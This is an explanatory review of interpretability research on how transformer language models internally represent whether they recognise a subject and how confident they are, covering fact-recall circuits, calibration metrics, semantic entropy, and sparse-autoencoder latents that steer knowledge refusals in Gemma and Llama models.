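# How language models represent what they know and how sure they are: evidence from inside the network

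## What knowledge and confidence mean inside a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, can be as fluent as its true ones. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, look for signs of possible errors in the numbers a network computes before and while it answers. They have found internal signals that track whether a model recognises the subject of a question, whether its answer will probably be right, and what confidence it will state if asked. Most of the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Findings from one of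 these models may not hold in others.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to two nearly identical questions. Asked "Which sport does Michael Jordan play? Answer in one word.", the model replied "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name that belongs to no known athlete, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. When the model was given plain text to continue, without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

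The two questions differ only in the surname, so whatever makes the replies differ must start there and reach the point where the answer begins. The network could have a signal for familiar names that is present for Jordan and absent for Batkin. It could store a sport for Jordan but none for Batkin. Or it could put most of the predicted probability on one sport for Jordan and spread it over a dozen for Batkin. Telling these possibilities apart requires a rough picture of how a transformer works.

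### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for instance, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position and leaves the rest as it was. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position a hidden state. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

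$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part and $m$ that of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including the current one, then adds a transformed, weighted mix of their hidden states to the current position's hidden state. The MLP works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head can use only what other positions have computed before its layer runs, so the model sometimes has to compute a result separately at the current position because an earlier position produces it a few layers too late.

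After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model picks or samples the next token from those. A produced token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability it received. The logit margin is the gap between two logits. A margin of 2 in favour of YES over NO makes YES about 7.4 times as probable as NO, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

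### How a fact travels from the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older open models recall facts: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 queries that it answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right next token is "Apple". They then disabled parts of the computation and checked how this affected the answer.

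Their account has three steps. In the first, MLPs in the early layers add information associated with the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues saw this by treating that hidden state as if it were the final one and listing the highest-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, these included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" at layer 22 of GPT-J. In the upper-middle layers of both models, close to half of the top 50 tokens at this position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the MLP output over ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

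Next, the relation (the "is owned by" part) reaches the last position of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the tokens outside the subject's name, the probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45%. This effect occurred at lower layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject's tokens. In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer delivered an update to the last position whose top token was the final answer. In the subject's own hidden state, that token ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were selecting one association from many rather than just copying the top-ranked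 one.

Later papers often simplify this account. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that early layers enrich the representation of the subject, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last position, and upper layers extract the attribute. The two versions differ slightly on whether the attribute is selected while attention moves the information or afterwards. In both, attention connects a subject stage to an answer stage, and most of what researchers have since found about familiarity and confidence relates to one of these parts.

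Similar routes appear in other models, but the early stage varies. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open models, where early attention heads gather the name into its last token and later heads fetch attributes from there. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and confirmed that early MLPs are important in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers mattered more. A familiarity signal in a Qwen model may therefore form in a different place than it does in GPT-2.

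Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their account doesn't cover what a model does when it has nothing to recall, a gap that matters for Batkin. Cheang and colleagues ran comparable interventions on wrong answers too, in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For example, a model that lacks facts about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". In errors of this type, the subject's tokens influenced the output much less than in correct recall, but in another type of error they influenced it just as much as in correct recall.

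### Four things that pass for knowing

That other type of error is easiest to see with a famous name. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but text about him often mentions Chicago, and a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". It would be odd to say either that this model doesn't know who Obama is or that it knows the answer. The word "know" has at least two meanings here, and in the literature on confidence it often has four.

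Recognising a subject means that something inside the model responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar names. A model can recognise a person, and even hold many facts about them, without holding the requested one. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do this when Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's own contributors, it declined to name one. Karpathy's name was familiar enough that whatever stopped the model from answering about Batson did not stop it here, but the model either lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it.

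Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. They counted an error as driven by a learned association with the subject if the distribution moved further than it did on average for correct answers. Of 12,293 queries, LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 correctly. It made 1,406 association-driven errors, like the Obama example, and 7,381 errors without such a link, like the Brenda Johnston example, so about one error in six was association-driven. The true share may be higher, because the cut-off is strict enough that some correct answers must also fall short of it. The share is also larger for better-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were association-driven errors and 34% were errors without such a link, compared with 1% and 94% among the least viewed. A signal that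 only tracks familiarity will therefore miss more of the errors on the subjects people ask about most.

The probability of the answer's tokens is a third quantity, which measures how likely a string is as a continuation. It depends on the answer's wording as well as its truth. If a model is sure that the sport is basketball but could equally well write "Basketball" or "He plays basketball", the probability is split between them. Conversely, "Chicago" can have a high probability after Obama's name simply because the two words often appear together.

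The confidence a model states when asked is more output text, produced by the same next-token machinery, and it need not match the other three. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various players, films, songs and cities. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for those it had no facts about, although its hidden states separated known names from unknown ones fairly well. Stated confidence can also be only weakly related to token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) combined six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in Gemma 3 27B, and together these explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence.

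### Scoring a confidence signal

Suppose a model answers five questions and states its confidence in each answer. It is 90% confident in two answers, and both are right. It is 60% confident in two others, and one is right. It is 20% confident in the last, which is wrong. Its overall accuracy is 60%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in five pairs and ties in the sixth, the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

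Calibration asks something else, namely whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here the gaps are 0.1 in the 90% group, 0.1 in the 60% group and 0.2 in the last, which gives an ECE of 0.12. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all five are put in one group, the average confidence is 64% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE drops to 0.04 even though the model hasn't changed.

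The Brier score doesn't require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and the five answers score 0.116.

If all five confidences were 60% instead, the answers would form one group whose confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE would be zero. But every right answer would tie with every wrong one, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and nobody could use the confidences to decide which answer to check. Dividing the original confidences by ten causes the opposite failure, because the ranking stays the same but the confidences become far too low.

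| Confidence given to the five answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 20% | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| The first row divided by ten | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The Brier score penalises both faults, but a single score doesn't show which one a model has. Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.12 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, the same as in the first row, but an AUROC of only 0.71. Gemma's stated confidence is therefore about as well calibrated on average as the invented model's, but much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens distinguished them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75.

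### Asking more than once

All of this treats confidence as something attached to one answer. Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. A naive comparison of the strings would count "Basketball" and "He plays basketball" as a disagreement. *Semantic entropy*, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, compares meanings. The procedure samples $M$ answers, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, adds up the probabilities of the answers within each group, and computes the entropy over the groups:

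$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability that falls on meaning $c$.

If ten draws about Michael Jordan produce eight versions of "basketball" and two of "baseball", the entropy is 0.50, using natural logarithms and counting every draw equally as a simplification of summing probabilities. If the model has to guess about Michael Batkin, ten draws might give five different sports twice each, for an entropy of 1.61. The entropy is zero when every draw means the same thing.

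Semantic entropy is not a probability, so researchers can evaluate it with AUROC but not with ECE, unless they first convert it to a 0-to-1 scale. It measures agreement among sampled answers, so a model that completes the Obama prompt with "Chicago" all ten times gets a semantic entropy of zero even though every answer is wrong. It also requires several answers per question, whereas a large part of the appeal of estimating uncertainty from hidden states is that it needs only one answer.

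### Finding a signal and showing that the model uses it

The simplest way to look for such a signal is to decode it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries. Researchers collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the label. If it predicts well on fresh questions, then information related to correctness is present at that layer and position, but this doesn't show that anything later in the network depends on that information. A hidden state also holds thousands of numbers, and fitting a probe will pick up anything in them that correlates with the label, including traces of how obscure the topic is. Another way to search is with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many rarely active components.

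Kumaran and colleagues give an example of the difference. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question together with the answer it had produced earlier, and asked for a confidence category. They then steered the model by adding a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence trials to its hidden state during the run. Steering at the line break right after the answer pushed the stated confidence up or down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering one token later had no effect. Yet probes could read both the correctness of the answer and the stated confidence at either position, so probes alone could not have shown which signal affected the model's stated confidence.

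Two similar interventions are activation patching and ablation. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it is enough to produce the first run's behaviour. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

These methods have weaknesses too. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features in Claude 3.5 Haiku quite hard, relative to their normal activity, before the replies changed, which they took as a hint that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ablation can also mislead by removing too little. In their Qwen-based models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring the output of early attention layers in a damaged run recovered much of the right answer's probability, which suggests that those layers are important. But cutting the same layers out of the restored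 flow of information hardly lowered that probability. They suspected that the cut had not really suppressed attention, so they zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time, and the early layers again appeared important.

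## Sparse features that separate known from unknown subjects

Sparse autoencoders split hidden states into thousands of directions without using labels, which linear probes need. Researchers then search for directions that match something of interest. Ferrando and colleagues used this method on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the main steps on Llama 3.1 8B. They found some directions that are active mostly on names the model has facts about, and others that are active mostly on names it has no facts about. Steering with these directions changed whether the models answered or refused, though it worked better in some of the three models than in others.

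### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

A single entry in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because most entries help to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each direction in it a latent or feature. An SAE for hidden states of 768 numbers might have a dictionary of 16,384 latents, with about 60 active on any one token.

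The first half of the network, the encoder, computes a score for each latent $j$ from the hidden state $x$, and sets the score to zero unless it passes that latent's threshold:

$$u_j = x \cdot w_j + b_j, \qquad a_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction $d_j$ for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation $a_j$ and adds up the results to reconstruct the hidden state:

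$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Training adjusts the weights, thresholds and directions to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \lVert a \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert a \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. The first term penalises poor reconstructions and the second penalises using many latents. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every hidden state over its whole dictionary, and no single latent would have to mean anything. The hope is that sparsity forces each latent to stand for something that recurs in text, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. SAEs with a learned threshold for each latent are called JumpReLU SAEs. Another common type, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

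The decoder equation also explains why adding a latent's direction steers the model. Suppose that only latents 12 and 40 are active, with activations of 3 and 5. The hidden state is then roughly $b_{dec} + 3d_{12} + 5d_{40}$. Adding $4d_{12}$ gives $b_{dec} + 7d_{12} + 5d_{40}$, about what the hidden state would have been if latent 12 had had an activation of 7. The later layers then work from this altered state. But when a dictionary has more latents than the hidden state has entries, its directions can't all be perpendicular to one another, so a strong push along one direction also changes the scores of others.

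Ferrando and colleagues used existing SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models, and from a similar collection for Llama.

### Searching for a familiarity signal

To search the dictionaries, Ferrando and colleagues needed names that each model knew and others that it didn't. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free online database, along with facts about each one. For players, the facts were birthplace, birth date and teams, and for cities they were country, population, elevation and coordinates. Each model then completed sentences about these facts. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

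They read the hidden state at the last token of each name, which is where Geva and colleagues had found early layers collecting information about the subject. For each latent, they calculated how often it was active on known and on unknown subjects. The difference is the latent's separation score:

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of subjects on which latent $j$ has an activation above zero. The score for known subjects is the same difference with the sign reversed. Suppose that a latent is active on 231 of 300 unknown players and 12 of 200 known ones. The shares are 0.77 and 0.06, so the latent has a separation score of 0.71 for unknown players. A latent that is active on every name gets a score of zero.

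A latent that scores high on players alone could be specific to obscure athletes, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of subject. The invented scores below show the effect of this rule.

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

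Latent A is better on three of the four types, but the rule selects latent B because it works on all four. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text, since those could hardly be specific to names. They called the two selected latents the known entity latent and the unknown entity latent.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The lowest scores across types also rose towards the middle layers, so the latents there separated names better and were more general. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns.

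The highest-scoring latents in Gemma 2 2B respond to small changes in a name. The known entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown entity latent is active on the altered versions "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known entity latent on only 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown entity latent was inactive on almost half of the titles. As they acknowledge, some of the titles may have been in the training data anyway, for example because an older song has the same name.

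### Making the model refuse or answer

This is only a correlation. To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of each model, which had learned in further training to decline some questions it lacked the information to answer. They call this knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request. They asked 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type and counted the replies that contained a typical refusal phrase, such as a statement that the model lacks access to real-time information.

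They then steered the model by adding a latent's direction to the hidden states at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown entity latent raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of subject. The model even declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known entity latent lowered refusals slightly. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but the steered model made up an answer.

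To test whether the model needs the direction, they removed it from the weights. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that points along the direction $d$ (a vector of length 1):

$$W_{new} = W - W d d^{\top}$$

After this change, no layer can add anything to the residual stream along $d$. The modified Gemma 2 2B refused far less often, which suggests that its refusals depend on something the layers write along $d$.

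The SAEs were trained on activations from the base model, which had no chat training, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused an existing signal rather than building a new one. Such a signal is also useful to a base model, because text about an obscure person continues differently from text about a famous one, even when it contains no refusals.

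The steering was very strong, though. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state in the layers where the latents were found. If the two vectors are perpendicular, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the added direction and only 0.45 with the original hidden state (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The later layers then receive mostly the intervention. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, to separate the effect of the particular direction from the effect of adding such a large vector. These runs controlled for the steering but not for the removal of the direction from the weights.

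Their example of a player named Leo Barnhorst, who is unknown to Gemma 2 2B, shows how the effect depends on steering strength. Without steering, the model answered that he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 100, it still answered Germany. At 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find anything about him. At 500, within the main experiment's range of 400 to 550, it began describing him as a professional soccer player. At 1,100, the reply was no longer a sensible answer. For this question, increasing the strength beyond 200 didn't reliably make the model more cautious.

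The effects were weaker in the other two models, though Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B already refused most questions about unknown subjects, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown entity latent increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but steering with the known entity latent did not reduce refusals. The evidence that the unknown signal can trigger a refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that the known signal can prevent one. However, Lindsey and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which known-answer features suppress refusals.

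### Less attention to the name

If a model has a signal for unfamiliar names by about layer 9, that signal could influence the attention heads that later fetch facts from the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked at two such heads in Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3). For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promote tokens such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". For the song "Boombastic", they promote tokens such as "Jamaican" and "reggae".

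Both heads attended more to the last token of known names than to that of unknown names. Steering with the unknown entity latent reduced their attention even for known names, and steering with the known entity latent increased it. The unknown entity latent could plausibly interfere with recall by reducing attention to the name, so that less information about the subject reaches the position where the answer begins.

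To check whether any large enough change to the activations would have the same effect, Ferrando and colleagues compared each top latent with ten random latents on 100 prompts, averaging over the later heads. They used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the strength they had used for refusals. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the top latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction, along with the results for the new songs.

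| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New songs on which the known entity latent was active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| New songs on which the unknown entity latent was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known entity latent raised attention more than a random latent | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown entity latent lowered attention more than a random latent | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

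The exception is Gemma 2 9B, whose top-ranked unknown entity latent hardly reduced attention. The second-ranked latent reduced it in 9 of 10 comparisons, so the model may still have the mechanism, but the selection rule didn't rank the most effective latent first.

It's also unclear how much of the refusal effect depends on changes in attention. In the refusal experiments, Ferrando and colleagues added the direction at the end of the user's message as well as at the name. Adding it at the end could have affected the later layers directly, without changing how much the heads attended to the name.

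Ferrando and colleagues also steered the models while asking "Are you sure you know" a given subject. Gemma 2 2B tends to answer "Yes" to this question regardless of the subject. Steering known subjects with the unknown entity latent reduced the logit margin of "Yes" over "No", and steering unknown subjects with the known entity latent increased it. They describe the effect as slight. The latents strongly affect whether the model answers but only weakly affect whether it says it knows the subject, so the two behaviours probably depend on partly different signals.

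### A different latent for wrong answers

The latents above concern the subject of a question. In the same study, Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that the coming answer will be wrong, using a different model, token position and score. The model was Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the first Gemma generation, which is different from Gemma 2 2B. They dropped the questions it refused to answer and compared its hidden states just before right and wrong answers. They took these states at the token "model", which comes after the user's message and introduces the reply, and used an SAE for layer 13 of 18.

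They compared each latent's average activation before right and wrong answers, rather than how often it was active, using a t-statistic (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error). This can pick up a latent that is active before most answers but more strongly before wrong ones. They again chose the latent with the best worst-case score, this time over films, cities and songs. They left out players because the model refused almost every question about them.

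On new questions, the latent's activation separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

In ordinary web text, the same latent is active on passages about missing information, such as news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that the police have not disclosed someone's condition. So the latent seems to represent the general idea that something is unknown, and it seems to be more active before wrong answers. But this part of the study only measured the latent's activity, so it doesn't show that the model uses the latent to decide what to write.

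### Self-knowledge or familiarity

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the entity latents may be a form of self-knowledge, meaning that the model represents something about its own abilities. They add that this self-knowledge may cover only the recall of facts about subjects. A simpler reading is that the latents reflect how familiar a name is. Familiar names are usually the ones a model has facts about, so the two readings predict the same activations in most cases.

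We can't settle this from the labels, which are noisy. A model might correctly guess the genre and year of a song it has never seen, and the song would be labeled known. Or it might know a player well but miss the three facts in the dataset, and he would be labeled unknown. Discarding subjects with one right answer removes some of these cases. Random labeling mistakes would tend to lower the separation scores, so they can't easily explain why some latents score so high. The bigger problem is that the labels are confounded with fame. A subject counts as known if the model recalls at least two facts about it, and most such subjects appear often in the training data.

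Ferrando and colleagues tested one version of the simpler reading, that the latents only reflect how predictable the tokens of a name are. Once a model has read "Michael", it can predict "Jordan" much more easily than "Joordan". They compared the latents' activations with the probability of each token in a large collection of web text and found correlations between 0.00 and 0.07 in all three models. The correlations are low partly because the latents are rarely active. If a latent were simply on or off, and on for 0.5% of tokens, the correlation would be only about 0.035 in size even if those tokens were half a standard deviation less predictable than the rest. Ferrando and colleagues also found that tokens with an active unknown entity latent tended to be somewhat less predictable. And the test measures predictability in context rather than how often the model saw the name in training, so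 even a common name can be hard to predict where it appears.

Two details fit the familiarity reading better. First, the unknown entity latent becomes active for "Michael Joordan", although a human reader would take this for a typo and still know which sport he played. The latent seems to respond to the name as written, but the example doesn't test whether the misspelling also stops the model from recalling the facts. Second, the latents have a small effect on the model's answer to the "Are you sure" question. If they were the model's record of what it knows, one would expect them to matter most when someone asks whether it knows something.

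Stronger evidence comes from models that recognise names but can't answer questions about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, using 42 well-known, 42 obscure but real and 42 made-up names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. It uses simple measures of how activations are spread out rather than SAE latents. In all four models, these measures separated the well-known names from the obscure real ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. Yet under strict grading the models, from smallest to largest, gave fully correct answers for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 well-known athletes. Under more lenient grading, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

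In these models, familiarity was almost perfectly readable at a size where nearly all the answers were wrong. A clear known-versus-unknown signal can therefore exist in a model with very little knowledge, though this doesn't prove that Gemma's latents work the same way. Cheang and colleagues' Obama-type errors also support this. A familiarity signal is also enough to explain most of what Ferrando and colleagues observed, because a chat model that refuses whenever a name is unfamiliar will refuse in many of the cases where it should, without representing anything about its own abilities.

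### Does the signal extend to other kinds of questions?

A general signal for whether a model can answer should work for more than names. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched for one in a chat version of Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. They started with 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage, and looked for single latents at the last token that predicted whether a question was answerable. They then tested the best latents on four other datasets without searching again.

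On new questions of the original kind, the best latents were about 80% accurate at layer 31, while an ordinary linear probe reached about 90%. Several latents also worked on equations, where the task was to tell whether every variable's value was given. A few worked on another set of passages and on questions about celebrities, but they did badly on yes/no questions. The linear probe didn't generalise reliably either and did poorly on the celebrity questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did no better elsewhere than the best single latent.

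The celebrity questions are the closest to Ferrando and colleagues' setting. One prompt mentions an article about either the actor Gerard Butler or an unknown person called Tania Scott, and asks whether the model knows their age. At layer 20, the latents selected using passages mostly failed on this task. Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for it in the same dictionary only when they searched with celebrity questions. This suggests that recognising a person and noticing that a passage lacks the answer depend on different features, and it supports the narrower reading of the entity latents. Questions about players, films, cities and songs all test recall of facts about a named thing.

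It also matters for anyone who hopes to use such latents as a warning signal. Heindrich and colleagues' main problem was that the usual search didn't find the good latents that existed. A latent chosen on one kind of question may not work on another.

### Would another dictionary contain the same latents?

SAE training starts from random numbers, so a second SAE trained on the same hidden states might not have an unknown entity latent. If it didn't, the latent might reflect the first SAE more than the model.

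Individual latents often fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random starting point. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed in their starting points shared only 30% of their latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

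The results were somewhat better for JumpReLU SAEs, the type Gemma Scope uses. Between 60% and 62% of their latents were stable and 3% to 5% were unstable, again in GPT-2. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments or punctuation, and removing them changed the model's predictions little. A latent that is active on unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs, and whose direction matters for refusals, doesn't fit that description well. It is therefore more likely to be stable, but its behaviour alone can't confirm this.

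Even unstable latents may reflect a real signal in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space of hidden states. One SAE might represent familiarity with one latent while another splits it among three. In that case, the model contains the familiarity signal, but the SAE determines how it is divided into latents.

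The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE in Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a latent in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the hidden states almost as well, so good reconstruction is not evidence that individual latents are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study draws conclusions about single latents.

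A readable description also doesn't guarantee that a latent reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic methods still produced convincing descriptions for many latents. Very few of those latents reappeared in other runs.

Ferrando and colleagues used published SAEs and didn't retrain them, so we don't know whether the same latents would appear if the SAEs were retrained. But they found similar latents in three models, using SAEs from two separate collections, which strengthens their case. Steering also tests a direction's effect on the model directly. If steering with a direction makes Gemma 2 2B refuse, that result doesn't depend on whether another SAE would include the direction. It is still unclear whether the two latents are natural units of the model's computation or convenient divisions of something broader.

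Lim and colleagues offer a way to narrow this down using only one SAE. In small Pythia models, they used six statistics of that SAE to predict which latents would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, with closer latents more likely to reappear. But they tested only TopK SAEs, so the method would need checking before use on Gemma Scope.

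An informal replication, posted on an online forum in 2026, suggests that the signal may be spread more widely. It compared English and Arabic prompts in Gemma 2 2B using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output instead of reconstructing its input. Boosting thousands of features specific to Michael Jordan on a prompt about the fictional Michael Batkin made "basketball" the most likely sport. In Arabic, a boost of the same size disrupted the prediction. Removing the features that several famous names shared had less effect than removing a larger random set. The post covers too few prompts to support conclusions about languages in general, but its results justify a proper multilingual study.

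### Why use sparse features at all?

Heindrich and colleagues' linear probe beat the best sparse latents on the kind of question they had labels for, which is a common result. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations that compared SAEs with simpler methods. In one, classifiers using SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B did no better than classifiers using the model's hidden states across 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In the other, SAEs were worse than simple methods at detecting 500 given concepts, and worse than prompting or fine-tuning at getting a model to write about them.

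Peng and colleagues attribute the failures at detection to the SAE's reconstruction, which loses some of the information in the hidden state, so a classifier that sees only the latents has less information to use. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for, which a probe can't do because it only tests for a concept chosen in advance. They don't rule out using SAEs for detection, and they cite some newer, more positive results.

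Ferrando and colleagues' study is only partly a case of discovery. They decided beforehand to look for a difference between known and unknown subjects, and a linear probe trained on the same labels might have separated them as well or better. The SAE let them show that one direction, learned without those labels, works across four types of subject. The "unknown" latent in Gemma 2B IT is a clearer case of discovery. They searched for anything that differed before right and wrong answers, and found a latent that is also active on news reports about undisclosed facts. A probe trained on right and wrong answers would have scored each answer but would not have revealed that connection.

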